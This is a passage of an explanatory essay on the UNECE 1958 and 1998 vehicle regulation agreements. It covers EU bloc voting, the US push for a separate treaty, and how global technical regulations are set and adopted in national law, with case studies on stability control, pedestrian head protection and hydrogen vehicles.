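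American documents partly support this. NHTSA and EPA reported that in April 1996 the EPA listed an "equitable voting structure" among its conditions for joining. The criteria the United States presented to WP.29 in November 1995 also covered voting rights. Neither statement mentions the EU, although the EU had the most votes.

At that time, a regulation needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least half of the parties present. It failed if more than one-third of all parties then objected within six months. Once the EU joined in March 1998, it could cast the votes of its 15 member states together. The table shows the effect in January 1999 if every party voted. The first column uses NHTSA's figure of 28 European parties. The second uses the accession dates in UNECE's guide, which give 32 voting countries, including Japan.

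| | 28 parties | 32 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt a regulation | 19 | 22 |
| Votes the EU needed from other countries | 4 | 7 |
| Votes against needed to block it | 10 | 11 |
| Votes the EU held | 15 | 15 |

The EU could therefore block any regulation by itself, but it could not pass one alone if every party voted. By NHTSA's count, though, its 15 votes were enough for a quorum and would have passed a proposal against as many as seven opponents if the rest had abstained, while the United States would have had one vote.

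A country that lost a vote could still object and not be bound by the result, though, and under the 1995 text this applied to amendments as well as new regulations. So the United States would not have had to accept European rules on its own roads. The risk was that the EU could veto any regulation based on an American standard while European rules continued to spread to other markets.

The dates also limit how much the EU's bloc vote can explain. The EU was not yet a party when the United States proposed a separate agreement in May 1997. Fourteen of its members were parties in their own right and might well have voted alike, since they shared many vehicle rules, but the bloc vote came later. American negotiators could have foreseen it because the 1995 text provided for it, but the EPA's request for fairer voting does not prove that this was their concern.

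Other governments raised similar concerns years later. In November 2014 Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Russia asked WP.29 for the four-fifths voting threshold that Revision 3 later adopted (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft declaration of the European Commission on the voting threshold*, 2014). India has still not joined, although it approves vehicle models before sale and so has no conflict over self-certification. It told the same meeting that it would ideally prefer decisions by consensus, and that it wanted a way to validate other countries' test agencies and to settle disputes.

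### How a revision became a second agreement

The United States first tried to change the 1958 Agreement. WP.29 had approved a revision in August 1994, and France then formally proposed it. The United Nations sent the French proposal to the parties on January 16, 1995, in the notice *Agreement Concerning the Adoption of Uniform Conditions of Approval and Reciprocal Recognition* (1995). On the same date, UNECE issued an American alternative, *Proposal for draft Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Technical Regulations for Vehicles* (1995), which its catalogue describes as a proposed revision of the 1958 Agreement. Only parties could formally propose amendments or object to them, so the United States had to persuade the parties to take up its draft. No party objected to the French text, and it took effect in October 1995.

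That revision opened the agreement further to countries outside Europe and allowed regional organizations such as the EU to join. NHTSA acknowledged that the revision had reduced the obstacles to American membership, but the US government decided that more amendments were needed.

In November 1995 the American delegation presented its criteria for a truly global forum, and the NHTSA administrator, Ricardo Martinez, declared that the United States would sign an agreement that met them. He repeated this at an industry conference in Washington the following April. By then his conditions, as NHTSA and EPA summarized them, were that:

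- the major vehicle-producing countries and regions have an appropriate voice in setting priorities
- WP.29 give equal consideration to all relevant national rules
- it adopt only regulations supported by careful analysis and good science.

The EPA asked for much the same, along with open membership and transparent proceedings.

None of these conditions concerned self-certification. NHTSA and the EPA also made clear that signing would not commit the United States to adopt any regulation, and that each one would have to go through the normal American rulemaking process. They wanted a vote on the rules and the freedom to decline them. The existing agreement already let members decline regulations, so the main American objection was that it did not give the United States a fair say in writing them.

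At the Washington conference, American and European carmakers jointly recommended that their governments join the 1958 Agreement and help write new regulations, with the aim of adopting as many as feasible. They also wanted certification procedures that both sides would recognize. American manufacturers now put more stress on protecting the domestic system. In comments on a planned global regulation for automated driving, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, wrote that harmonization "must complement, not undermine" American regulation, and counted self-certification among that system's strengths.

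In October 1996 the United States submitted another text, *Proposal for the revision of the Agreement of 20 March 1958* (1996). By May 1997 it had instead proposed a separate agreement, in *Proposal for a draft Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations* (1997). In its footnote, NHTSA wrote only that talks with the parties had shown a parallel agreement to be the most desirable course. The amendment rule was probably part of the reason, since a single objection could defeat any change to the 1958 Agreement. About 30 countries belonged to it, and many relied on mutual recognition for their trade. A new treaty let the United States have the terms it wanted without asking those countries to give anything up.

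In August 1997 the United States asked for further changes to the draft. It wanted the text to make clear that a country that abstained on a rule would not have to start the process of adopting it, as UNECE's *Additional Modifications Proposed by the U.S. to the Proposal* (1997) shows. It also wanted to remove any suggestion that the agreement's committee could impose a binding decision in a dispute. The EU's governments authorized negotiations that November, and the United States, the EU and Japan then submitted a joint draft. On June 25, 1998, the United States became the first country to sign the resulting agreement, which requires consensus to establish a rule.

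Even so, consumer organizations, including Public Citizen, feared that governments would write rules in Geneva without enough involvement from the American public, and that those rules would decide the outcome of later rulemaking at home. According to NHTSA, an insurers' association warned at a public meeting in June 1998 that other countries might use the global rules to challenge stricter American standards under world trade law. An agreement that obliged NHTSA to accept foreign approvals would presumably have met stronger opposition.

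## The 1998 Agreement: common rules that each country adopts itself

The United States signed the agreement on June 25, 1998, but the agreement needed more members before it could take effect. The drafters wanted the EU, Japan and the United States in from the start, so they required at least five parties, including all three. If this didn't happen within 15 months, the agreement would need eight parties, including at least one of the three. The EU completed its approval only in February 2000. By then six parties had joined, including all three big markets, but the minimum had risen to eight. Russia became the eighth party on July 26, 2000, according to the United Nations treaty record, and the agreement entered into force 30 days later.

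### From a national rule to a global one

UNECE's *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998) lets a country propose its own standard as the model for a GTR. If the United States wanted to do this with its seat belt standard, it would first ask the Executive Committee, in which every contracting party has a seat, to add the standard to a list called the Compendium of Candidates. It would send the text of the standard, any available evidence on costs and benefits, and the names of any voluntary international standards on the subject. A country can request a listing for any rule that it has applied, applies now or has adopted for the future. UN Regulations don't need a listing, because the experts must consider them anyway.

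To list a candidate, the Committee needs the support of one-third of the parties present and voting, or one-third of the votes cast, whichever is easier to reach. That third must include the EU, Japan or the United States. The two counts differ because the EU is one party but casts a vote for each of its member states that has joined the agreement. In March 2011, for example, 12 parties voted on an amendment to the GTR on safety glass, and the EU voted for 14 member states, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That made 25 votes. If the same parties had voted on a candidate, the EU could have listed a European rule by itself, while the United States would have needed the support of three other countries.

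A listing gives a rule no legal force, but it guarantees that experts will study the rule when they draft a GTR on the same subject. The listing lapses after five years unless the Committee renews it by the same vote. In September 2025 the United States proposed five-year extensions for several of its listings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *United Nations Agreement*.

Any party can then propose the GTR itself, and the Committee can refer the proposal to a working party, one of WP.29's expert groups. If candidate or UN Regulations already cover the subject, the experts review all of them, along with the cost and benefit studies filed with them. If none do, the experts must examine whether a new rule is technically and economically feasible and compare its benefits and cost-effectiveness with those of the alternatives. Either way, they must consider whether governments could also establish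 the rule under the 1958 Agreement and explain in a written report why they rejected other approaches.

The Committee can send a weak report back. Otherwise it votes on the GTR, which needs consensus, meaning that no party present and voting objects. At least half of the parties must attend, counting the EU and its member states as one, which is 13 of 26 on the current treaty list. Amendments need consensus too, so one country can also keep an outdated GTR from changing.

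A country that objects must send the UN Secretary-General a written explanation within 60 days. If it doesn't, it counts as having voted in favor, and presumably takes on the duties of a country that did. If every objector misses the deadline, the GTR is established on the day after the 60 days end. The agreement sets no standard for the explanation, so a government can probably block a GTR with a short letter, and the rule mainly discourages objections that a government would not defend in writing.

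Countries with doubts can abstain instead of voting no. They then count as not voting, so the GTR can still pass, and they take on none of the duties that follow a yes vote.

Consensus can also let one party's internal delays hold up a rule for everyone. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1999), which set out how the EU would take part, the EU would vote against any GTR it had not approved under its own procedures. The Council of the European Union still fixes the EU's position before each WP.29 meeting.

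### What a yes vote commits a country to

Article 7 sets out what countries owe one another once a GTR exists. All the notices go to the Secretary-General.

| Situation | What the country must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It voted in favor | Submit the GTR to its own process for adopting such rules, and "seek to make a final decision expeditiously" | None |
| It decides to adopt | Give the date on which it will begin applying the GTR | 60 days after the decision |
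| It voted in favor but decides not to adopt | Give notice of the decision and the basis for it | 60 days after the decision |
| It voted in favor and is still undecided after a year | Report the steps it took that year and when it expects to decide | 60 days after the end of each year |
| It lets in products that meet the GTR without adopting it | Give the date on which it began to do so | 60 days after it began |
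| It plans to repeal or change a GTR it has adopted, or to stop letting in such products | Give notice of the plan and the reasons | Before it decides |

A government that votes for a GTR must first consider adopting it, but is not required to adopt it. There is no deadline for the final decision, so the government can stay undecided for decades as long as it files a report every year. The agreement has no penalty for a government that stops reporting. If two countries disagree about what the agreement requires, they first negotiate. They can then jointly ask the Executive Committee to settle the matter, which it may do by consensus, so either country can block a decision.

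The main pressure comes from publicity, since anyone can read the reports (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status of the 1998 Agreement of the global registry*, 2025). The UNECE secretariat first compiled a document for monitoring the reports in 2007, seven years after the agreement took effect (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status of the 1998 Agreement*, 2019).

The newest GTR, on automated driving, shows how the timetable works. The Executive Committee established it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the vote was on the Wednesday, which was June 24. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Francois Guichard, the secretary of the working party that drafted it, said that Canada, China, the EU, Japan,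 the United Kingdom and the United States had endorsed it, which he took as a sign of "strong momentum toward global adoption". If those governments voted in favor, each must now start its own adoption process. Any that is still undecided on June 24, 2027 must send its first report by August 23, 2027.

Voting for a GTR does not make it law in the EU either. The Commission pointed out in 1999 that an established GTR would still have to go through the EU's legislative procedure.

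### Accept, adopt and apply

Annex A of the agreement gives three ordinary words precise meanings. Take Canada and the imaginary GTR on seat belts:

- Canada **adopts** the GTR when it writes it into Canadian law.
- Canada **applies** the GTR from the date on which it requires manufacturers to comply. This may be years after adoption, and a GTR can recommend a minimum period for manufacturers to prepare.
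- Canada **accepts** products under the GTR if it lets in belts that meet the GTR while leaving its own law unchanged. A manufacturer could then build to either the Canadian rule or the GTR.

Acceptance in this sense differs from the duty to accept approvals under the 1958 Agreement. Canada would accept belts that comply, but it could still decide what proof of compliance to ask for. Canadian officials might find a German certificate persuasive, but they would not have to treat it as conclusive.

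The 1998 Agreement lacks many of the 1958 Agreement's provisions. It does not provide for approval numbers or marks that other countries must honor, or for one government to check another's laboratories. It also has no procedure for reporting faulty products to a foreign authority, since no country relies on a foreign approval. A GTR must contain the test method, but each country decides who runs the test.

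The preamble also recognizes the right of national and regional authorities to keep or adopt rules stricter than the global ones. NHTSA's summary gives California as an example of an authority below the national level. A GTR can include less strict levels, mainly for developing countries, and a country that chooses one must declare which. Two countries can therefore adopt the same GTR but apply requirements of different strictness.

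In its August 2000 policy, NHTSA predicted that some GTRs would lead to identical national rules and others to rules that differed without conflicting. It explained that safety needs vary with traffic, the mix of vehicles, drivers and rates of seat belt use.

### One belt, two markets

Suppose the EU and the United States have both adopted the GTR on seat belts and now apply it. The GTR specifies how the laboratory must mount the belt and requires the belt to hold against a pull of, say, 15 kilonewtons. A manufacturer wants to sell the same hatchback in Germany and Ohio.

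In Germany the car still needs type approval, so a technical service has to run or supervise the test. The belt holds, and the approval authority uses the test report in deciding whether to approve the car. To sell the car in Ohio, the manufacturer can use the same report to satisfy itself that the belt meets the American standard, then certify the car on its own label. It doesn't matter to NHTSA who ran the test, because the agency doesn't approve cars before sale.

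The order matters, though, because if the manufacturer had tested the belt in its own Michigan laboratory without a technical service present, the result could support its American certification, but the German authority would presumably want a second test with one present.

Whether one test is enough also depends on how closely the two governments followed the GTR:

| How the EU and US rules compare | Tests the manufacturer needs |
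|---|---|
| Same method, same force | One |
| Same method, but the United States requires 18 kilonewtons | One, if the laboratory pulls to 18 |
| Only one of them has adopted an amendment that changes the method | Two |
| Same test, but the United States also requires a device for locking a child seat | One shared test and one for the device |

The manufacturer saves most in the first two cases, because it can build one belt for both markets and needs only one set of test equipment. In the last case, it could still build one belt for both markets if it put the locking device on every car.

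The shared test does not change who is responsible. If NHTSA later buys the car from a dealer in Ohio and the belt breaks at 13 kilonewtons, the agency can order a recall despite the German approval. The German authority also has good reason to investigate, since the belt has failed a test identical to its own, but the 1998 Agreement does not require NHTSA to inform the German authority or require that authority to act.

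The manufacturer might save less between two countries that both use type approval, such as Germany and India. Even if India had adopted the same GTR, the manufacturer would still need a separate Indian approval, and the agreement would not stop India from requiring a test in an Indian laboratory. If it did, the manufacturer would save on design but not on testing.

### The American argument over Geneva

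On June 17, 1998, eight days before the United States signed, NHTSA held a public meeting about how Americans could follow and influence the new process. The consumer groups feared that negotiations in Geneva would settle American rules in advance. NHTSA replied that it could not change any safety standard without following the procedures American law requires. This was correct but didn't fully answer the concern, because an agency that has negotiated a text for years and then voted for it may find it hard to consider the public's objections with an open mind.

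Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, asked NHTSA to publish its positions before each negotiation and to seek public comment at home before changing any of them. The agency thought this would make negotiations "very lengthy and unwieldy."

NHTSA published a draft policy in January 1999 and held a workshop the following month. Groups representing carmakers, motorcycle makers, tire makers and automotive engineers supported the draft. Consumer groups wanted a binding regulation, because a new administration could ignore or revoke a policy statement. They also asked NHTSA to vote for a GTR only if it was at least as protective as the existing American standard, reflected the best available technology and took future technology into account. Some commenters argued that countries should harmonize only test procedures and devices, not performance requirements.

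The final policy of August 2000 was a compromise. NHTSA refused to bind itself, on the grounds that it needed room to experiment with an unfamiliar process. But it added the policy to the Code of Federal Regulations, as an appendix to its rulemaking procedures, and promised to ask for written comments at set points:

1. The first round concerns the proposal. If the proposal is American, NHTSA asks for comments before submitting it. If another country made it, NHTSA asks once a working party has taken it up.
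2. The second round concerns the text and report that the working party recommends, before the United States votes.
3. If the Committee establishes the GTR and the United States voted for it, NHTSA publishes a further notice, asking whether to adopt it as an American standard.

The first two rounds go beyond ordinary American rulemaking. They address the fear about Geneva by letting people object before the government has committed itself to anything. NHTSA also planned public meetings before WP.29's three annual sessions. It declined to ask for comments every time a draft changed, and it dropped an idea from 1998 to include private advisers in the American delegation. Outside groups could still attend WP.29's sessions, but only organizations with consultative status at the UN could take part in the working parties' discussions. Consumer groups complained that all but two of these organizations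 represented manufacturers.

NHTSA also reordered its goals. The 1999 draft had listed advancing safety first, harmonizing standards second and preserving the ability to meet American safety needs third. The final policy calls continuous improvement of safety the "paramount" goal and puts standards that fully meet American needs ahead of harmonization, which it describes as mainly a matter of raising American standards to the best practice abroad. NHTSA did not accept the consumer groups' three conditions for a yes vote, but it promised to let these goals guide its votes and to consider whether each GTR would suit the United States as a standard.

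The policy was still in the Code in January 2025, according to the copy on FindLaw, a legal information website, and NHTSA used it for the automated driving GTR. NHTSA published its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) on January 23 and asked for comments on the draft's technical merit, possible conflicts with American standards and the effect on innovation. It gave the public 30 days to comment and extended the period in February, as APTA's *Notice and request for comments on a proposed Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows.

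By then experts had been drafting for five years. In the same week as the notice, the working party sent the draft on for a vote in June, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Commenters could realistically influence the American vote and any later American rule, but probably not the main content of the text. The consumer groups' worry about timing was reasonable, although the final American decision remains open.

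### How the terms met the American objections

The terms largely met the conditions that the NHTSA administrator had set in 1996. Consensus gives the United States more influence than a fairer count of votes would have, because a single American objection blocks a GTR just as the EU's 14 votes do. The Compendium of Candidates presents American standards to the experts, who must explain in their written report why they chose something else.

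Leaving adoption to domestic rulemaking removed the legal obstacles, since Article 7 requires American agencies only to begin their normal process. NHTSA expected to publish a proposal, or an advance notice of one, and then decide under the same laws as for any other standard whether to adopt the GTR. Once adopted, a GTR becomes an American safety standard, and NHTSA enforces it like any other.

The United States gave up influence over other countries in exchange for these protections. Any country can veto a GTR that American regulators want, and countries can keep adopting European rules under the 1958 Agreement, where the United States still has no vote. Every other party is also free not to adopt a GTR, so if Japan votes for one modeled on an American standard, American carmakers have no assurance that Japan will put it into law.

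## What happened to the global regulations in national law

Governments had established 26 GTRs by the end of 2026, judging by the number of the newest one. Newly Possible's wiki page *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists that GTR, on automated driving, as No. 26. The total works out to about one a year since the 1998 Agreement took effect, and roughly half concern emissions or energy use rather than safety. Over the same period, the UN Regulations under the 1958 Agreement grew in number from 110 to at least 185, although some of the new ones repeat the content of a GTR.

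A GTR binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it, so what governments did after establishing the GTRs matters more than how many they established. The table covers four of the main safety GTRs, with times counted from the month governments established each one.

| GTR | United States | European Union | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control, June 2008 | Had its own rule 14 months earlier | Compulsory on new car types after 3 years 5 months | Compulsory on most new car types after 4 years 4 months | Voluntary standard in 2014 |
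| Pedestrian protection, November 2008 | Proposed a rule after 15 years 10 months | Had similar rules already; UN Regulation after 4 years | Had similar rules already | Voluntary standard in 2009, compulsory one in 2024 |
| Hydrogen vehicles, June 2013 | Two rules after 11 years 7 months | UN Regulation after 2 years | Same UN Regulation as the EU | Mostly voluntary standards |
| Electric vehicle safety, March 2018 | Rule after 6 years 9 months | Amended UN Regulation after about 3 years | Same UN Regulation as the EU | Compulsory standards after about 2 years |

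The United States took only 27 months to bring its door lock standard into line with the first global technical regulation (GTR), which dates from November 2004. It has been slowest where adopting a GTR would have meant regulating something new, as with pedestrians and hydrogen.

### One global text, two kinds of law

After governments agree on a safety GTR, WP.29 often turns its content into a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement. The pedestrian GTR became UN Regulation No. 127 this way, according to a NHTSA notice in the Federal Register (2024). The EU then makes the UN Regulation a requirement for type approval, and other countries that apply the regulation must accept approvals granted under it. The United States starts from the same GTR but writes an FMVSS through its normal rulemaking, which produces a similar rule but no approval for other countries to recognize.

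The 1958 Agreement also gives governments a stronger reason to complete harmonization than the 1998 Agreement does, because its members accept one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' commentary *Automakers slam the GTR process* (2013) argues that such mutual recognition requires common tests and limits. Without it, each government asks whether a common rule is worth the cost of changing its own. Governments dropped an early plan for a GTR on brakes largely because their existing rules hardly differed, so harmonizing them would have saved few lives and little money. With mutual recognition, a manufacturer could at least have tested its brakes once for every market.

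### Stability control: an American rule goes global

Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to spin or slide, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to set requirements for technology that prevents rollovers. In April 2007 the agency issued FMVSS No. 126, which required stability control on all new light vehicles by September 2011. NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it.

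The test uses a machine to turn the steering wheel, because no two drivers would turn it in the same way. With the car coasting at 80 km/h, the machine steers sharply one way, then the other, holds the wheel there for half a second and straightens it. One second later, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 percent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds at no more than 20 percent. A system could meet these limits by barely letting the car turn, so the car must also move at least 1.83 meters sideways shortly after the steering begins.

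The United States proposed this standard as the model for a GTR, and governments established GTR 8 in June 2008. The EU made stability control compulsory on new car types from November 2011. In March 2013 it explained to WP.29 in detail how it had put GTR 8 into EU law and suggested that other parties do the same, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

GTR 8 is probably the agreement's best result, but the United States had to change very little because it already had the rule. European manufacturers had sold cars with stability control since 1995, so the EU might well have required it without the GTR. The GTR probably helped more by letting manufacturers run much the same test for several markets.

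The American standard may also move away from the global one. NHTSA's 2026 rulemaking agenda includes a plan to adapt FMVSS No. 126 to automated vehicles without manual controls. According to a passage quoted by the law firm Sidley, the current text "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel". If NHTSA changes the standard before WP.29 amends GTR 8, the United States will have a different rule from the global regulation modeled on its own standard.

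### Pedestrians: the tests

When a car hits someone crossing the road, it usually strikes them from the side, near the knee. The front edge of the hood then hits the hip or upper leg, and the upper body swings down until the head strikes the car. GTR 9 includes tests of the hood for the head impact and the bumper for the leg impact.

For the head test, a laboratory fires a dummy head at the hood at 35 km/h, which represents a car hitting a pedestrian at 40 km/h. A 3.5-kilogram head represents a six-year-old, and a 4.5-kilogram head represents an average man. The laboratory runs a flexible wire from the ground up over the front of the car, then uses the child's head on the part of the hood between 1.0 and 1.7 meters along the wire and the adult's head between 1.7 and 2.1 meters.

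Sensors in the headform record its acceleration, from which the laboratory calculates the head injury criterion (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (average acceleration between *t*₁ and *t*₂)^2.5

Acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g), time is in seconds, and the interval can last at most 15 milliseconds. A steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives 0.01 × 100^2.5, or 1,000. Because of the exponent, raising the acceleration to 124 g for the same time gives about 1,700. NHTSA associates a HIC of 1,000 with an 11 percent risk of a severe or worse brain injury, and 1,700 with a 36 percent risk.

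Under GTR 9, the score must not exceed 1,000 over two-thirds of the tested hood area and 1,700 over the rest. The higher limit allows for hard objects beneath the hood that are difficult to move. A hood can fail because it is too stiff, or because it is so soft that the head reaches the engine.

In the leg test, the laboratory fires a dummy leg at the bumper at 40 km/h. The original GTR limited sideways knee bending to 19 degrees, knee shear to 6 millimeters and shin acceleration to 170 g. Governments later replaced this dummy leg with a more advanced one. High bumpers, such as those on many pickups, can undergo a separate test with a dummy thigh.

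### Sixteen years before a proposal

NHTSA had tried to protect pedestrians long before there was a GTR. In 1981 it proposed limiting the force of a bumper on an adult's leg at 20 miles per hour, but it gave up the plan because the likely remedy, a softer bumper, proved impracticable. In 1991 it held a public meeting on hoods, where every vehicle manufacturer said that meeting the head test would require at least some major redesign. The agency dropped that plan too, for reasons that included cost, doubts about the benefits and international harmonization.

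NHTSA worked with European and Japanese researchers on common tests and was a main contributor to GTR 9. The United States joined the consensus for the GTR in November 2008, which obliged it to submit the regulation to domestic rulemaking. Nearly 16 years later, on September 19, 2024, NHTSA published a proposed standard, FMVSS No. 228. It wrote in the notice that the proposal "initiates the process of adopting" the GTR.

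The proposal covers only the head test. NHTSA was still deciding whether and how to add the leg test. The agency had estimated that the lower-leg test and the head test each account for about 38 percent of the potential benefit of the GTR's tests against serious and fatal injuries. The head test matters much more when only severe and fatal injuries are counted.

NHTSA attributes the difficulty mostly to wording. It found that the GTR did not cover some hood designs or was unclear about them, and American law requires a standard precise enough for a manufacturer to certify against. The proposal does not specify how many points NHTSA would test or how far apart they would be. Because NHTSA could test any point, a manufacturer would have to make sure that every point met the limit that applied there.

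Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the delay. In NHTSA's own tests of American cars from model years 1994 to 2021, 75 of the 87 impacts inside the test area scored below 1,000, and 85 scored below 1,700. Two pickups from the mid-2000s had no impacts above the proposed limit. The agency estimated that the standard would cost about $3 to $4 per vehicle and prevent about 67 deaths a year, after allowing for automatic brakes that detect pedestrians, though some of the people saved would still be injured.

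The need for pedestrian protection was also growing. American pedestrian deaths rose from 4,739 in 2000 to 6,516 in 2020, while deaths among people inside passenger vehicles fell.

### Two readings of the same sentence

Governments have also long disagreed about whether the GTR's two-thirds rule applies to the hood area with or without the untested strip around its edge. The headform is 165 millimeters across, so the laboratory leaves a strip half that wide untested.

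If the hood area measures 1.5 square meters and the strip takes up 0.3, that leaves 1.2 to test. On NHTSA's reading, two-thirds of the whole hood area, or 1.0 square meter, must score 1,000 or less, and only 0.2 can score up to 1,700. On the European reading, two-thirds of the area left to test, or 0.8 square meters, must score 1,000 or less, and 0.4 can score up to 1,700.

The carmakers' federation OICA proposed changing the GTR to the narrower area in 2011, and the Netherlands took up the idea that November. A new version, Amendment 3, followed in 2021. The United States supported neither, and governments had not adopted the change by September 2024. In 2022 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wrote to NHTSA on behalf of carmakers to support the European reading.

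NHTSA compared the two, using equivalent lives saved, which combines deaths and injuries and discounts benefits that arrive later:

| | NHTSA's reading | European reading (Amendment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $60 million | $60 million |
| Equivalent lives saved a year | 54.9 | 32.3 |
| Cost per equivalent life saved | $1.10 million | $1.87 million |
| Annual net benefit | $593 million | $324 million |

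These figures use a discount rate of 3 percent. NHTSA assigned both readings the same cost, which probably favors its own reading, since protecting more of the hood could require more redesign. Even so, governments that agreed on the same text in 2008 got substantially different levels of protection from it.

The United States gained little control over what other countries did by refusing to support Amendment 3. UN Regulation No. 127 already uses a smaller strict area than the one NHTSA finds in the GTR, so European approvals use the smaller area whether or not the GTR changes. NHTSA also noted that the United States had not agreed to any of the amendments that passed. A single objection would have blocked them, so the United States presumably abstained or was absent.

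### Ratings arrive before the rule

The public initially had until November 18, 2024 to comment on the proposal, but NHTSA extended the deadline after a request. Consumer Reports strongly urged NHTSA to adopt the rule. Smart Growth America's *The US could catch up to an international safety standard* welcomed the attempt but called the GTR a decades-old rule that falls short. That complaint has some basis, because pickups and large SUVs made up about 22 percent of U.S. sales in 2020. NHTSA asked whether it should extend the head test to the grilles of large vehicles, which might strike a child's head.

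FR Tracker's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024), a page that follows the rulemaking, listed only the proposal and the extension as of February 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

Meanwhile, pedestrian tests reached the United States through consumer ratings. In November 2024, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* adopted most of the pedestrian tests used by Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating program. These tests are close to those in GTR 9 and include the leg tests that the proposed standard leaves out. The ratings were due to start with model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) postponed them by a year. On September 18, 2026, NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had met the criteria.

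A car that fails a rating test can still be sold. NHTSA argued in 2024 that ratings could not replace a standard. When stability control and rear-view cameras were part of its ratings but not yet required, only about 70 percent of vehicles had them. Buyers also choose a car mainly to protect and please themselves, so they may care less about a rating that protects people outside it.

### Hydrogen: a shared leak limit and separate crashes

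Hydrogen cars store fuel in tanks at up to 700 times atmospheric pressure. GTR 13, which governments established in June 2013, sets tests for the tank, such as repeated filling, bursting and exposure to fire. It also limits leakage after a crash to an average of 118 liters of hydrogen a minute over an hour, measured at standard temperature and pressure. The drafters chose this limit to roughly match the energy in the gasoline that American rules let a conventional car leak.

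The GTR lets each country use its own crash tests. Japanese and US regulators can therefore apply the same leak limit after different crash tests, and a car that passes in one country may need another test in the other.

WP.29 turned the text into UN Regulation No. 134 within two years. Governments revised the GTR in 2023, and a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add the revised provisions to the UN Regulation.

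The United States waited until January 2025, when NHTSA issued two standards based on the GTR. FMVSS No. 307 covers the vehicle's fuel system, including leaks after a crash, and FMVSS No. 308 covers the storage tank. They apply to hydrogen vehicles of every weight, whereas the original GTR covered only light ones. They also use American crash tests.

This delay probably did much less harm than the delay on pedestrian protection. Very few Americans drove hydrogen cars, and the main models came from Toyota and Hyundai, which also had to meet the rules in Japan, Europe or South Korea. A hydrogen car designed for several markets would have needed a tank that passed tests like the GTR's even while the United States had no standard.

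### "Only seven" in fifteen years

In 2013, the American Automotive Policy Council and ACEA, which represent American and European carmakers, told the US trade representative that the GTR process had achieved little, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They said governments had harmonized only seven safety regulations in fifteen years, and proposed that the United States and the EU accept cars built to either side's rules.

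The carmakers' count of seven GTRs was correct, and it even overstated progress on cars, because two of the seven dealt with motorcycles. The other five covered door locks, window glass, head restraints, stability control and pedestrian protection. However, the carmakers counted from the signing of the agreement, which took effect only in August 2000, and left out the GTRs on emissions. Governments also established GTRs on hydrogen vehicles and on side impacts with poles before the end of 2013.

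GlobalAutoRegs replied that the count was irrelevant because WP.29 exists to make vehicles safer and cleaner at a lower cost, so a rule is worth harmonizing only if the benefit justifies the effort. Some national differences also reflect different needs. American regulators worried about tire pressure after blowouts on large SUVs, while Europeans, with smaller cars, cared more about how much fuel the tires wasted, so an identical rule might have served one side badly.

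Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also opposed the carmakers' plan, fearing that a deal between the United States and the European Union would bypass the principles of the 1998 Agreement.

The reply is stronger on shared research. Australia led much of the work on the pole impact GTR, Japan led much of the work on minimum noise for quiet vehicles, and China was investing heavily in electric vehicle safety. Each country could use the others' results without repeating all the work. Shared research continues under the current program. For example, a late 2026 paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs develops ways to predict brain injuries from the motion of a crash dummy's head.

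Shared test instruments let a regulator make some use of a foreign test even if its own limit is stricter. Before a laboratory can use the child headform from the pedestrian test, it drops the headform in a standard way and checks that the peak acceleration falls between 245 and 300 g. NHTSA dropped 12 child headforms 60 times in all and found an average of 273 g, with a standard deviation of about 6 percent, so laboratories in different countries can measure a hood with nearly the same tool.

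The reply is less convincing on enforcement. It gives good reasons why a country might decline a GTR, but the United States voted for the pedestrian GTR and supported the research. The country then left pedestrians without a binding standard, even though it eventually estimated the benefits at about ten times the costs.

### Missing reports

Anyone who wants to check how many countries have adopted a GTR soon runs into gaps. WP.29 has complained for well over a decade that some countries do not send their yearly reports:

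- In June 2012 it asked countries that had voted for a GTR but not sent annual reports to comply, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1998 Agreement, Global Registry, and Compendium of Candidates* (2012).
- In November 2013 the Executive Committee noticed that some countries had voted on corrections or amendments to a GTR but never on the GTR itself. It agreed to clarify what they had to report, as GlobalAutoRegs records.
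- In November 2024 the secretariat was to contact the heads of delegations whose notifications were still pending, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024).
- In June 2025 the committee repeated its request and pointed out that a country must report each year even if it has done nothing (GlobalAutoRegs).

Some reports may be missing for administrative reasons. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the secretariat reminded governments at one session that it would not process emailed reports, because the UN's lawyers required countries to send them through their missions in Geneva. A country could therefore have adopted a GTR and reported it by email, yet still appear inactive.

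In November 2024, the United States and China submitted reports on their implementation of the global regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, reports from India and China reached the secretariat shortly after the November 2025 status document closed. But countries that have postponed adoption have the least reason to report, so the published record is more reliable for adoptions that a government wanted others to know about than for those it postponed.

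### What adoption cannot measure

Even complete reports would not show how much the 1998 Agreement changed. The United States had a stability control rule before GTR 8, so counting that rule as an adoption would credit the agreement with a decision Congress and NHTSA had already made. The EU and Japan also regulated pedestrian protection before GTR 9.

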